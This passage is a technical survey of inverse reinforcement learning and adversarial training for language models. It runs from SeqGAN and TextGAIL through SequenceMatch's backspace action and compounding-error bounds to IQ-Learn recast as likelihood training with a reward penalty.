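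Researchers tried these methods to address a weakness of behavioural cloning that they called exposure bias. The policy is trained to continue text from the dataset, but when it generates, it has to continue its own text. A discriminator looked like a remedy because it scores text the policy has generated.

### Why a discriminator's gradient stops at a token

Generative adversarial networks (GANs) were already producing good images. Pixel brightness is continuous, so calculus can be used to calculate how much slightly brightening each pixel would change the discriminator's score. The chain rule then gives the effect of each weight in the image-generating network on that score.

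In text, sampling blocks the discriminator's gradient from reaching the policy. The policy computes a probability for every token, but the discriminator receives only the token that is drawn. If a small change in the weights raises the probability of "cat" from 0.300 to 0.301, the draw almost always comes out the same and the score doesn't change. Occasionally a different token is drawn and the score jumps, but neither case gives a slope to follow. *SeqGAN* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) describes the problem from the discriminator's side: its gradient recommends a slight change to its input, but the vocabulary probably has no token that is a slightly changed "cat".

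They avoided the problem by treating the discriminator's score as a reward. Their method, REINFORCE, is a policy gradient algorithm, which needs the value of the reward but not its slope:

gradient of expected reward = average over sampled texts of (reward × gradient of log π(text))

In an invented example, a policy writes "cat" with probability 0.3 and "dog" with probability 0.7, and a discriminator scores them 0.8 and 0.4. Making "cat" more probable raises the expected reward at a rate of 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. A single sample estimates this rate as 0.8/0.3 = 2.67 if the token is "cat", and as −0.4/0.7 = −0.57 if it is "dog". The estimates average to the correct 0.4, but seven samples in ten wrongly make "cat" less probable. The noise gets much worse with thousands of tokens to choose from at each of twenty positions. *Training Language GANs from Scratch* (de Masson d'Autume, Rosca and colleagues,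 2019) describes the main alternative, which replaces the random draw with a smooth approximation and gives less noisy but biased gradients.

SeqGAN's discriminator scored only complete sequences. To estimate the reward for a token in an unfinished sequence, Yu and colleagues had the policy complete the sequence several times from that point and averaged the discriminator's scores. In one test, they trained policies on 10,000 sequences generated by an "oracle", a recurrent network with random weights. They then scored each policy by the average negative log-probability that the oracle assigned to its samples, where lower is better. SeqGAN scored 8.74 and likelihood training 9.04. In a second test, 70 experts on Chinese poetry judged 54% of SeqGAN's poems to be human-written, compared with 42% for likelihood training and 60% for real poems.

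### A reward for every token

In *Toward Diverse Text Generation with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2018) described two weaknesses in this approach. A discriminator that becomes too accurate rejects everything the policy writes, so good and bad attempts earn about the same reward. The policy also tends towards mode collapse, repeating a few safe patterns and ignoring the rest of the data.

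To address the first weakness, they trained a simple feed-forward network to reward each token based on its context. To address the second, they added entropy to the policy's objective. This gives maximum-entropy IRL, in which the probability of a text is proportional to exp(return). Training started from a likelihood-trained policy and alternated between reward steps, which follow the maximum-entropy gradient, and policy steps, which use a policy gradient to raise expected return plus entropy. They again estimated the value of a partial text from sampled completions.

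Strictly, the reward gradient requires samples from the soft-optimal policy for the current reward, but the policy being trained has not yet reached that optimum. Shi and colleagues corrected for this by weighting each sampled text by exp(return) divided by the policy's probability of generating it. If two texts have the same return and the policy generates one half as often, that one gets twice the weight. This avoids solving a full reinforcement learning problem at every step, but a few heavily weighted texts can dominate the batch. A ratio of ten reward steps to one policy step worked best.

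They also gave a theoretical reason to expect more diversity. A GAN penalises the policy for writing anything absent from the training data, whereas exp(return) is never exactly zero. That helps only if the reward is fairly smooth, because a reward network that gives every unfamiliar text an extremely low return makes exp(return) practically zero.

The experiments covered the oracle's sequences, 80,000 image captions averaging 13 words, and 80,000 sentences from film reviews averaging 20 words. Their measures of quality and diversity use BLEU, which scores how many short word sequences a text shares with reference texts. Forward BLEU measures quality by comparing generated texts with real ones. Backward BLEU measures diversity by comparing real texts with generated ones, so it falls if the policy leaves out patterns that people use. LeakGAN, in the table below, is a variant of SeqGAN whose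 policy also receives information from inside the discriminator.

| Measure | Likelihood training | SeqGAN | LeakGAN | IRL | Real data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle score, 20 tokens (lower is better) | 9.04 | 8.74 | 7.04 | 6.91 | 5.75 |
| Oracle score, 40 tokens (lower is better) | 10.41 | 10.31 | 7.20 | 7.08 | 4.07 |
| Captions, forward BLEU-5 | 0.434 | 0.439 | 0.632 | 0.542 | 0.557 |
| Captions, backward BLEU-5 | 0.508 | 0.469 | 0.506 | 0.609 | 0.601 |
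| Captions that people took for real | 20.5% | 45.0% | 54.3% | 55.0% | 72.5% |

On film reviews, people judged 46.3% of the IRL sentences to be real, compared with 20.5% for SeqGAN and 38.5% for LeakGAN. The test used only 20 sentences per method, with 20 judges for each.

On these numbers, IRL beat likelihood training in both quality and diversity, but the BLEU scores are not very reliable. LeakGAN's forward score is higher than that of real captions, which Shi and colleagues attribute to mode collapse, since safe phrases match many references. Their own method's backward score is also slightly higher than that of real captions. Shi and colleagues neither removed the entropy bonus nor varied the size of the reward network, so the experiments can't show which part of the method helped or whether a simple reward made the difference.

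### The temperature test

Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues (2018), in *Language GANs Falling Short*, argued that such comparisons with GANs had put likelihood-trained models at a disadvantage. Text can be sampled from a language model at different temperatures. A temperature α raises each token's probability to the power 1/α and rescales the results to sum to one. At α = 0.5, probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 become two thirds, one sixth and one sixth. Lower temperatures give text with fewer errors but more repetition. The GAN papers had sampled from the likelihood-trained model at α = 1, which favored diversity over quality.

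On the oracle's 20-token sequences, Caccia and colleagues' likelihood-trained model scored 9.40 at α = 1 (lower is better), worse than any of the adversarial methods. At α = 0.4 it scored 5.50, much better than the 6.91 that Shi and colleagues had reported. This was also better than the 5.75 for the oracle's own sequences, which shows that the score means little by itself. At α = 0.001 the model reached 4.58 by writing practically the same sequence every time.

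To fix this, they sampled from every model at a range of temperatures and plotted quality against diversity, judging one method better than another if it gave higher quality at the same diversity. On the oracle data and on a collection of news sentences, likelihood training beat every GAN trained by reinforcement learning along the whole curve. At α = 0.8, its BLEU-5 on the news data was 0.32, against 0.27 for LeakGAN. Its sentences were also more varied, with a Self-BLEU-5, which measures how much a model's sentences resemble each other, of 0.41 against LeakGAN's 0.51.

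Caccia and colleagues gave GANs the advantage in tuning. They built their own GAN from the best ideas in the literature and tried 300 configurations of it on each dataset, but only a sixth as many for likelihood training. They traced the GANs' apparent gains to a sharp drop in the policy's entropy as soon as adversarial training began, which made a GAN sampled at α = 1 resemble a likelihood-trained model sampled at a lower temperature.

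Other groups reached similar conclusions. *On Accurate Evaluation of GANs for Language Generation* (2018) found that an ordinary language model did at least as well as every GAN tested, and that in searches over training settings, adversarial training consistently made results worse. In *Evaluating Text GANs as Language Models*, Tevet, Habib and colleagues (2018) estimated the probabilities that GANs assign to text and found that the GANs did substantially worse than the best language models.

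This removes Shi and colleagues' advantage on the oracle data, where they had reported only quality. Their result on captions remains open, because Caccia and colleagues took the IRL score from the original paper and left the model out of their temperature curves. The entropy bonus may have protected the IRL model from the collapse that affected the others, but these experiments didn't test that.

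### Which part of the method helped

*Dialogue Generation* (Li, Kiseleva and de Rijke, 2018) tested the effect of the entropy bonus separately from that of the inferred reward. The models were trained to supply the next line in about 157,000 short exchanges from film scripts. One was a version of SeqGAN, a second added an entropy bonus, and a third, the full IRL model, also replaced the discriminator with a reward network that scored each word. Annotators rated replies from 0 (unusable) to 2 (natural and interesting). Replies averaged 0.40 with likelihood training, 0.39 with SeqGAN, 0.53 with the entropy bonus added and 0.54 with the full IRL model.

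Nearly all the gain in these ratings therefore came from the entropy bonus. In direct comparisons, though, annotators preferred replies from the model with the inferred reward in 36% of cases and replies from the entropy version in 27%. The models chose their replies by beam search, which looks for a highly probable reply instead of sampling one, so sampling temperature is unlikely to explain the differences. However, annotators agreed only weakly and rated 59% of the replies from both of the better models as unusable.

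*How Helpful is Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Table-to-Text Generation?* (Ghosh, Qi and colleagues, 2021) came closer to testing a small reward class. Its models turned tables of facts about people and animals into short descriptions. The reward was a weighted sum of five interpretable quantities, such as the share of the table's facts that the description mentions, its fluency and its BLEU score against the human description. On a combined measure of word overlap, likelihood training scored 30.40, reinforcement learning with the BLEU reward alone scored 34.17, and the best IRL version scored 34.38. Almost all of the improvement therefore came from using a reward at all rather than from inferring its weights.

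The inference also failed to converge when the reward included BLEU. The gradient in Ziebart and colleagues' method raises a weight as long as demonstrations score higher than the policy's texts. A human description compared with itself always gets a perfect BLEU score, which the policy can never match, so the weight on BLEU kept growing at the expense of the others. When Ghosh and colleagues dropped BLEU and applied the learned reward to new subjects, the results were mixed. A reward learned on politicians gave better descriptions of sportspeople than equal weights did (21.04 against 18.59), but one learned on sportspeople did worse than equal weights on academics (22.25 against 24.43).

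In 2022, researchers working on summarisation took the same approach, using IRL to learn the weights of a reward's components. They argued that setting weights by hand gets harder with each added component, and that hand-set weights carry over badly to new kinds of text.

### Pretrained networks on both sides

By 2020, pretrained models had made likelihood training a much stronger competitor. In *TextGAIL*, Wu, Li and Yu (2020) asked whether pretraining could also strengthen adversarial training. The policy was GPT-2 with 117 million parameters, and the discriminator started from RoBERTa, a pretrained model of similar size that encodes text rather than generating it.

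Wu and colleagues' discriminator compares a human text with a generated text for the same prompt and splits a probability of 1 between them according to how real each looks. The generated text's share is its reward. An ordinary discriminator soon rates all generated text near zero, but this comparison can still give a partial reward to text that is almost realistic. Wu and colleagues updated the policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy gradient method that limits how much each update can change the policy.

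TextGAIL also included human-written texts, called demonstrations, in its policy updates. At the start, they made up 30% of each batch, and this share shrank as training went on. Each demonstration had a fixed reward of 2. Because a policy gradient multiplies each text's reward by the gradient of its log-probability, a demonstration contributes twice the gradient it would in likelihood training, until PPO's limit applies. TextGAIL therefore combines likelihood training with training on an inferred reward.

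Wu and colleagues adopted the temperature test and used the same GPT-2, fine-tuned by likelihood training, as the baseline. On the automatic measures, TextGAIL had the better curve for image captions and no significant advantage for news sentences. It gained more consistently on two tasks with a prompt: writing a sentence that contains three given words, and ending a short story. Human judges then compared 100 pairs of texts for each task, with five judges to a pair:

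| Task | Preferred TextGAIL | Preferred likelihood training | Could not decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image captions | 31.2% | 27.6% | 41.2% |
| News sentences | 44.2% | 44.2% | 11.6% |
| Sentence from three words | 59.6% | 34.6% | 5.8% |
| Story ending | 60.5% | 23.4% | 16.1% |

Only the last two differences are statistically significant. When a story ended with the death of Ben's father, the likelihood-trained model continued, "Ben was happy that his dad was alive," while TextGAIL described Ben mourning. These two results are the best evidence from the period that an adversarial reward can improve on likelihood training, and they occur where the discriminator can check the text against a prompt.

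### Instability, weak discriminators and unfair baselines

TextGAIL worked only with all its safeguards in place. On the three-word task, its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts real text, was 14.85. Without PPO, training diverged and perplexity rose to 111, and without human text in the updates it rose to 133. SeqGAN's original training method also diverged when applied to the same pretrained models.

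Earlier systems had been just as delicate. Yu and colleagues found that if they updated the policy many times between discriminator updates, the discriminator fell behind and its rewards became misleading. Caccia and colleagues found that most published GAN code was prone to extreme mode collapse. The best configurations of their own GAN used long likelihood pretraining and the smallest learning rates, which suggests that adversarial training did least harm when it changed the policy least. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues trained a GAN on news sentences without likelihood pretraining, using a reward for every token, very large batches and a heavily regularised discriminator. Its samples were about as good as those of a likelihood-trained model, but its perplexity was 154, compared with 42 for the likelihood-trained model, so it gave real sentences much lower probability.

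TextGAIL's performance depended heavily on the quality of its discriminator. Wu and colleagues tested the discriminator on choosing the sensible ending of a story from two candidates, a task it had not been trained for. It was right 79.1% of the time, compared with 69.6% for the likelihood-trained GPT-2, which chose the more probable ending. A discriminator that started from random weights was right 51.2% of the time, close to chance, and using it lowered TextGAIL's BLEU score on the three-word task to 15.14, below the 15.74 of likelihood training. Adversarial training on some tens of thousands of examples evidently taught the discriminator little about which text makes sense, and most of what made its reward useful came from RoBERTa's pretraining. This also complicates the comparison with the baseline, which did not use RoBERTa.

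Poor metrics had made weak baselines harder to notice. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues built a model that predicts each word from only the previous four. Its sentences were very poor, yet its BLEU-5 score of 20.67 nearly matched the training data's 20.73.

Adversarial training of language models has since returned, with much larger networks and some of the old fixes. *Right in the Right Way* (2026), which combines human demonstrations with a verifier, trains the discriminator alone for the first 20 steps and keeps training it on older samples so that it doesn't forget them. Of the model's answers, it shows the discriminator only those the verifier has accepted, since otherwise the discriminator could succeed just by spotting wrong answers.

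## Compounding errors and a model that can delete tokens

Another argument for IRL concerns exposure bias and doesn't depend on rewards being simple. The text GAN papers mostly assumed that exposure bias was harmful, but researchers studying imitation in robots and games had already worked out how severe the harm could be.

### Why errors might grow with the square of the length

Suppose a policy imitates an expert over T steps, and in the situations the expert gets into it makes a mistake with probability ε per step. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting loss can grow with the square of T. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the bound for a task in which each step costs between 0 and 1:

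cost of the policy ≤ cost of the expert + T²ε

The policy can make its first mistake at any of T steps. After that it may be in a situation unlike any in its training data, where nothing limits its error rate, so one mistake can lead to errors on up to T steps.

For example, let ε be 0.001, and suppose that after one wrong token every later token is wrong too. A text of 100 tokens then contains 4.9 wrong tokens on average, and a text of 200 tokens contains 18.8, almost four times as many. If each mistake affected only its own token, the averages would be 0.1 and 0.2.

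Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, which runs the learner, asks the expert what to do in each situation the learner reached, and retrains on the enlarged dataset. If the learner then has error rate ε in its own situations, its total loss over T steps exceeds the expert's by at most uTε, where u is the most that one mistake can add to the loss if the expert takes over straight afterwards. For text, DAgger would mean paying people to continue thousands of half-garbled paragraphs. IRL can instead use a reward to score the policy's own texts without asking anyone.

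But u may be large for text. A car that drifts towards the verge can steer back and, a few seconds later, be in the same situation as if it had never drifted. A language model can only append, so a wrong token stays in the context, and there may be no good way to continue from it. In that case u is close to T and the improved bound is no better than the old one. Training a policy on its own samples can still teach it to avoid the wrong token, but perhaps not much about what to do after writing it. Swamy and colleagues raised the same doubt but made an exception for models that can backtrack.

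### Adding a backspace

*SequenceMatch* (Cundy and Ermon, 2023) adds an action that deletes the last token, so the model can backtrack. Measured as in the older bound, a mistake that the model deletes immediately adds two actions, however long the text is.

They also changed the training objective. Instead of fitting the next token in human contexts, SequenceMatch matches how often each situation occurs. The occupancy measure of a text so far, s, and a next action, a, is

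ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) π(a | s) Σ γᵗ P(the text at step t is s)

summed over all steps t, with a discount factor γ below 1. If the model and the data have the same occupancy measure, they also have the same policy, so perfect matching leads to the same place as likelihood training. The difference shows when the match is imperfect, because an occupancy objective can also penalise situations that only the model gets into.

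Ho and Ermon's adversarial method also matches occupancies, using a discriminator. Cundy and Ermon avoided adversarial training by adapting IQ-Learn, a 2021 method that computes the reward from the policy's own outputs. They used a χ² divergence, which averages squared relative differences between two distributions, to compare the data with an even mixture of data and model output. With a different divergence and no backspace, their objective becomes likelihood training with less weight on later tokens.

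Part of the paper's case for the new divergence is a toy example with one correct sequence and a small chance of leaving it at each step. The paper objects that the likelihood loss isn't a good measure of how often the model stays on the sequence. But in this example, the loss is exactly minus the logarithm of the probability of staying, so either can be calculated from the other. The paper's stronger point is that the likelihood loss doesn't depend on what the model does after it leaves the sequence.

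Human text contains no backspaces, so Cundy and Ermon had to put some in. Applied to an invented sentence, their procedure goes like this:

1. Take a human text, such as "The cat sat down".
2. With a small probability at each position, insert a random token and a backspace, giving "The cat piano [backspace] sat down".
3. Keep "sat" as the correct action after "The cat", so that the model doesn't learn to write "piano". The random token counts as an accident in the environment.
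4. Work out what the model should have in its context at each step. After the backspace this is "The cat" again, with "piano" masked out.

The example trains the model to choose "sat" after "The cat" and a backspace after "The cat piano". Stray words like "piano" aren't inserted when the model is in use, so its training conditions are slightly different. Cundy and Ermon accepted this bias because the model did worse without examples of deletion. Training starts with likelihood alone on the altered sequences, then phases in the new objective until likelihood makes up a fifth of the loss.

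### What SequenceMatch gained

The model in all the experiments was a fine-tuned Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. In the table, MAUVE measures how closely a collection of generated texts resembles real ones, and higher is better. The middle column shows results for likelihood training on sequences that contain deletions. The multiplication and translation rows use the higher of two rates of inserted errors.

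| Task and measure | Likelihood training | Likelihood with backspace | SequenceMatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text, MAUVE | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Web text, perplexity (lower is better) | 6.99 | 7.02 | 7.13 |
| Multiplication, accuracy | 49% | 50% | 56% |
| English to French, BLEU | 31 | 34 | 36 |

The margins of error are wide, at 2 to 3 hundredths for MAUVE, 3 to 4 percentage points for multiplication and 2 to 4 points for translation. On web text, likelihood training with an added penalty for repetition scored 0.89, within the margin of error of SequenceMatch's score. Cundy and Ermon also sampled every model at temperature 1, the setting that put likelihood training at a disadvantage in the comparisons with GANs, so a lower temperature might have narrowed the gap with SequenceMatch.

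Adding backspace without the new objective did not improve results on web text. On addition and subtraction in different number bases, SequenceMatch's new objective alone was only slightly better than likelihood training, but SequenceMatch reached 85–90% when the data also contained inserted errors. The two parts therefore seem to work best together, although the web-text comparison has no version with the new objective and no backspace. The choice of divergence also mattered a great deal, since a version with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which the original GANs used, reached only 60% on the same arithmetic.

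The model learned to delete wrong tokens. Given four arithmetic answers that began with wrong digits, it deleted the digits every time, and two of its four final answers are correct (Cundy and Ermon count three). A model's own mistakes are harder to catch than a stray word like "piano", because the model usually found those tokens plausible. The arithmetic results fit this. Inserting wrong digits into the training data raised accuracy, whereas inserting random tokens from the whole vocabulary helped only somewhat with SequenceMatch and not at all with likelihood training. However, targeted errors have to be designed for each task, and training on texts of 1,024 tokens took more than five times as long per step as likelihood training.

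### Why likelihood training may not compound errors

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, argued that under fairly ordinary conditions, likelihood training avoids errors that grow with the square of the text's length. The older bound starts from the average error per step, but likelihood training fits whole texts, so the relevant error is the chance that the policy departs from the expert anywhere in a text. Until the first departure, the policy and the expert have written the same tokens, so the chance of a departure is the same on the expert's texts as on the policy's own. A departure can reduce the reward by at most R, the full reward for the text.

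For an expert who always makes the same choice in the same situation, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ,

lost reward ≤ 8R · ln(2|Π|/δ) / n

where n is the number of demonstrations and |Π| is the number of policies in the class. Length doesn't appear. With a million policies, 10,000 demonstrations, R = 1 and δ = 0.05, the policy loses at most 0.014 of the reward, whether the texts have 100 tokens or 100,000.

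The guarantee doesn't depend on text length only if the policy class contains the expert's policy, the total reward stays bounded as texts get longer, and the class doesn't grow with length. The reward stays bounded when, for example, a whole answer is graded right or wrong. The assumption that the class doesn't grow is reasonable for a transformer, because it uses the same parameters at every position.

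The guarantee is weaker for human writers, who don't always make the same choice in the same context. The error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n instead of 1/n, though it still doesn't depend on length if the total reward is bounded. If every token can earn up to 1, so that R equals the length, the number of demonstrations required grows in proportion to the length for a consistent expert and to its square for one whose choices vary, as human writers' do. Foster and colleagues prove that no imitation method can avoid this in general, even if it can query the expert during training, so the squared growth isn't a general reason to prefer IRL. However, they cite earlier results in which IRL depends less on length when the transition rule is known, as it is for text.

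Foster and colleagues also constructed a two-step task that favours interaction. The expert's first action is very complicated to imitate, but the second is simple and can repair a bad first one. A learner that can ask the expert about its own mistakes needs only a few attempts, because it can fix a bad first step, whereas a learner with only demonstrations has to master the complicated action. The construction is artificial, as they admit, but it resembles the reasoning for giving a model a backspace, since noticing a bad token may be easier than never writing one.

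Experiments by Foster and colleagues partly support the theorem. In a simulated walking task and an Atari game, the gap between imitator and expert didn't grow as episodes went from 50 to 500 steps. In the one language task, where a small transformer had to close a string of brackets in the right order, the gap grew with length. They attribute this to longer strings needing a more complex policy, and found that the expert's weights, a rough proxy for complexity, grew accordingly. If ordinary prose behaves like the brackets, the main concern is whether the class stays the same size, as the theorem requires.

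### When no available model fits

A network also probably can't reproduce the distribution of human writing exactly. Rohatgi and colleagues studied this case, in which the class of policies the model can represent doesn't contain the expert. They compare distributions over whole texts by squared Hellinger distance, which is zero when the two are identical. The square root of this quantity limits how far the policy can fall behind the expert on any quality score from 0 to 1.

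Suppose the best policy in the class has a squared distance of ε² from the expert. Rohatgi and colleagues show that next-token prediction can produce a policy whose squared distance is on the order of ε²T, even with unlimited data. If ε² is 0.0001, the best policy trails the expert's score by at most 0.01. With T = 1,000 tokens, and ignoring constant factors, the policy from next-token prediction might have a squared distance of 0.1, which only guarantees that it trails by at most 0.32.

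A better objective may not help, because any method that fits the policy position by position can end up worse than the best policy by a factor proportional to T for a sequence of T tokens. But the proof uses a class with separate parameters for each position, unlike a transformer, and the best policy's squared distance is only 2⁻ᵀ. For 100 tokens that is about 10⁻³⁰, and a hundred times as much is still negligible. The result limits what anyone can guarantee, but it doesn't show that real language models have this problem.

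A method that compares whole texts can avoid the factor of T. The ρ-estimator, from statistics, picks the policy that does best against its strongest rival in the class, judged by the probabilities both give to complete demonstrations. The chosen policy's squared distance is within a constant factor of the best policy's, plus an error that shrinks as data accumulate. Rohatgi and colleagues note that the ρ-estimator resembles IRL methods, which also pit a policy against an opponent. But it never generates a text, so it avoids the factor without practice on the model's own samples.

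It is also too slow to use. For a simple class of language models with fixed features, Rohatgi and colleagues prove, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that no efficient algorithm can bring the factor down to a constant. This limit appears to cover IRL as well, because a language model needs only more computation to sample from its own policy. With a vocabulary of two tokens, an efficient algorithm can divide the factor by any fixed number, but that still doesn't make it constant.

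### When the correct prefix gives too much away

In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) consider the debate about accumulating errors partly beside the point. They accept that with a 1% chance of error per token, a text of 200 tokens has more than an 86% chance of containing an error. But such a model still picks the right next token 99% of the time, so a program that checked its output and backtracked could get good texts out of it. They are more concerned about tasks on which the model never learns to predict the right next token.

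Their example is a graph in which several paths of equal length lead out from a central point. The prompt lists the connections and names the centre and a goal at the end of one path. The model has to write out the path to the goal, which is easy to find by tracing backwards from there. But in likelihood training, the model predicts each point given the correct earlier points. After the first step away from the centre, it can look up which connection leads onwards from the last point. Only that first step requires planning, and the shortcut removes most of the training signal that would have taught it. Both a transformer and Mamba, a network of a different design, failed on new graphs of the same kind as in training.

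This is consistent with Foster and colleagues' theorem, which assumes that training comes close to the maximum likelihood. With five paths, a model that guesses the first step and gets the rest right falls short of the maximum log-likelihood by ln 5, or about 1.6, per text. That gap makes their bound uninformative for a reward between 0 and 1. A better policy in the class would fit the data better, but gradient descent doesn't find it.

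*Looking beyond the next token* (2025) treats exposure bias as a consequence of the same failure, and describes how a wrong early choice leads to later errors. Bachmann and Nagarajan avoided the failure in some settings by making the model predict several tokens without seeing the correct ones before them, although *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) notes that this didn't work consistently. Rewarding the finished path might also work, since a policy that has to write the whole path itself isn't given a correct prefix. That would be a reason to train on the model's own samples even if errors never accumulated, but Bachmann and Nagarajan didn't test such a method.

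### Recovering without deleting

Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, make it possible to test whether a mistake left in the context does lasting harm. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that models that answer directly make more errors once their context contains their own earlier ones. Removing old turns from the context of the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 let it keep going for longer, whereas prompting models to check themselves didn't fully solve the problem. This is good evidence for deletion, though removing old turns worked because the task didn't depend on anything far back. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) summarises the earlier paper's other main findings, which are that the effect didn't depend on model size and that it disappeared when models reasoned before answering.

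Other researchers inserted errors into a model's reasoning and let it continue. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), models openly corrected the error in 27% of cases and carried it through to a wrong answer in 28%. In the other 45%, they reached the right answer without mentioning the error. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that, on school mathematics problems, models from the DeepSeek-R1 family explicitly corrected fewer than 6% of the errors, yet gave the right final answer in 55–78% of cases with the error still in place. Qwen3-4B, another small reasoning model, openly recovered from 42.7% of the errors on those problems and 81.9% on a harder set. Evidently, these models can often reach the right answer despite a wrong step in the context.

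Noticing the error seems to be the harder part for models without such training. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) tested four open models and found that they failed to correct themselves mainly because they didn't detect their mistakes. But even when told where the mistake was, the models solved fewer than 40% of the problems. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) had models write their reasoning in separate steps, find the first wrong one, and start again from the step before it. This lets a model discard whole steps without IRL. It improved self-correction by 15–31% when an oracle checked whether each answer was right.

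Most reasoning models learned to recover from errors through reinforcement learning with a verifier, or through likelihood training on the output of a larger model trained that way. A model can therefore learn to recover through practice even if it can't delete tokens, and likelihood training can pass on this ability if the demonstrations contain corrections. Polished human answers usually don't contain any, so there is room for methods such as RARO, an adversarial IRL method whose models learned to search for answers without a verifier.

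## Likelihood training with a penalty on the implied reward

Adversarial imitation requires a discriminator, fresh samples from the policy and many safeguards. Wulfmeier and colleagues at Google DeepMind derived a form of IRL that needs none of these. It trains on demonstrations alone, and its loss is the likelihood loss plus the square of the policy's implied reward.

The underlying method is IQ-Learn, which Cundy and Ermon also adapted for SequenceMatch. It relies on the fact that the function Q determines both the policy and the reward, so it doesn't have to train two networks against each other. Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021) designed it for control problems, where it worked well with very little data. After training on a single demonstration, a simulated humanoid scored 5,227, close to the expert's 5,313, whereas Ho and Ermon's adversarial method reached 233.

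### From a contest to a single loss

IQ-Learn starts from the same contest between reward and policy as adversarial imitation. Training adjusts the reward r to increase the following quantity, and the policy π to decrease it:

average r on demonstrations − average r on the policy's texts − λ × the policy's entropy − ¼ × average r² on demonstrations

The first two terms favour a reward that separates human text from the policy's text. The last one keeps the reward from growing without limit. Every average discounts later tokens by a factor γ. Four steps turn this into a loss for a language model:

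1. Solve for the policy. For any fixed reward, the best policy is the soft-optimal one, and it satisfies r(s, a) = V(s) + λ log π(a | s) − γV(s′).
2. Remove the policy's texts. The average reward on them plus λ times the entropy is the average of r − λ log π, which by step 1 is the average of V(s) − γV(s′). Along a text, these differences cancel down to the value of the prompt. The demonstrations start from the same prompts, so averaging V(s) − γV(s′) over them gives the same number, and nobody has to generate anything.
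3. Cancel the reward. On the demonstrations, V(s) − γV(s′) again equals r − λ log π. The whole quantity becomes r − (r − λ log π) − r²/4, or λ log π − r²/4.
4. Rescale. Write V as λv, so that r = λ[v(s) + log π(a | s) − γv(s′)]. Then divide by λ and reverse the sign to get something to minimise.

The result has a factor of λ/4 in front of the square. Wulfmeier and colleagues absorb the quarter into λ, which gives

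loss = −log π(a | s) + λ [v(s) + log π(a | s) − γv(s′)]²

averaged over the tokens of the demonstrations. The bracket contains the value now, plus the log-probability of the token, minus the discounted next value. By step 1 this is the implied reward, up to scale.

Suppose a token has probability 0.5, the value is 2.0 before it and 1.5 after it, and γ is 1. The implied reward is 2.0 − 0.69 − 1.5 = −0.19. With λ = 0.1, the penalty adds 0.004 to a likelihood loss of 0.69.

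The values come from the language model itself. Before it outputs probabilities, the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token. Adding 5 to all the logits at one position leaves the probabilities unchanged, so likelihood training doesn't determine their overall level. Wulfmeier and colleagues treat the logits as Q, which makes v(s) the logarithm of the sum of their exponentials. The penalty therefore trains the logits' overall level, which was already in the network but didn't affect its probabilities.

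One sign in the published derivation is wrong. The term r²/4 comes from the convex conjugate of the function that defines the χ² divergence, f(x) = (x − 1)². The conjugate f*(t) is the maximum of t·x − f(x) over x, which occurs at x = 1 + t/2, so f*(t) = t²/4 + t. Garg and colleagues give this form, but Wulfmeier and colleagues print −t²/4 + t. With that sign, the loss would contain minus λ times the square, and training could lower it without limit by making the rewards bigger. Their final loss has the correct sign, so this looks like a misprint.

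Setting λ to zero gives ordinary likelihood training, so adjusting λ moves training between the two methods. In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) prove the corresponding result for IQ-Learn's own objective, which is the SFT objective when γ = 1 and there is no penalty on the reward. They conclude that SFT is itself a form of IRL, which is true in the weak sense that every policy has an implied reward. Garg and colleagues had already written down a version of the penalised loss for training without interaction, and noted its resemblance to earlier work on regularised behavioural cloning. Wulfmeier and colleagues added explicit control over the penalty through λ and tested the method on language.

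### Small rewards and simple rewards

The argument for IRL as an inductive bias requires favoring rewards with a short description, but this penalty favors rewards close to zero. For example, a large bonus for texts with exactly seven ones has a short description but can incur a heavy penalty. A reward that assigns a tiny arbitrary number to every token in every context incurs almost no penalty, even though its description is enormously long.

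The penalty pushes the policy towards an even choice among the tokens that people used. This is easiest to see at the end of a text. Suppose the demonstrators choose among three final tokens with frequencies 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. No value follows a final token, so the implied reward is v + log π. The best v is the average of −log π, and the penalty then equals λ times the variance of the log-probabilities. Likelihood training alone reproduces the observed frequencies. With the penalty, the first token's probability falls to 0.47 at λ = 0.1 and to 0.41 at λ = 0.5, and the other two tokens share the rest equally.

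An entropy bonus also makes token probabilities more even, but it does so across the entire vocabulary, including tokens nobody would write. The squared penalty averages over demonstrated tokens only, so it does nothing to favor tokens that never occur. This may be why the penalty reduced quality less than an entropy bonus did in the experiments.

Earlier in a text, the network can also reduce the penalty by adjusting its values. Take a demonstration of three tokens to which the model gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.5, with γ = 1. If the values before each token are 2.77, 2.08 and 0.69, all three implied rewards are zero. Each value is the sum of −log π over the remaining tokens. When a prefix occurs only once in the data, a flexible enough network can therefore eliminate the penalty without changing any token probability. Real networks can't predict exactly what comes next, so in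 practice the penalty adds the side task of forecasting from the prefix how improbable the rest of the text will be. That could well help a network learn about the structure of whole answers, but it is quite different from inferring a writer's goal.

The penalty also provides little guidance on unfamiliar text. In the table for ten-token texts, neither term of the loss affects the entries for prefixes missing from the demonstrations. Any guidance on such prefixes has to come from how the network generalises, as in likelihood training.

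Keeping rewards small can also conflict with faithful imitation. With γ = 1, the implied rewards along a text add up to v(prompt) + log π(text), so if every demonstrated token earned exactly zero, all the demonstrated answers to a prompt would have to be equally probable. *Beyond Imitation* treats exact imitation, with the penalty at its minimum, as the solution of the penalised contest. For a squared penalty, this holds only if the demonstrators give each of their answers to a prompt equally often.

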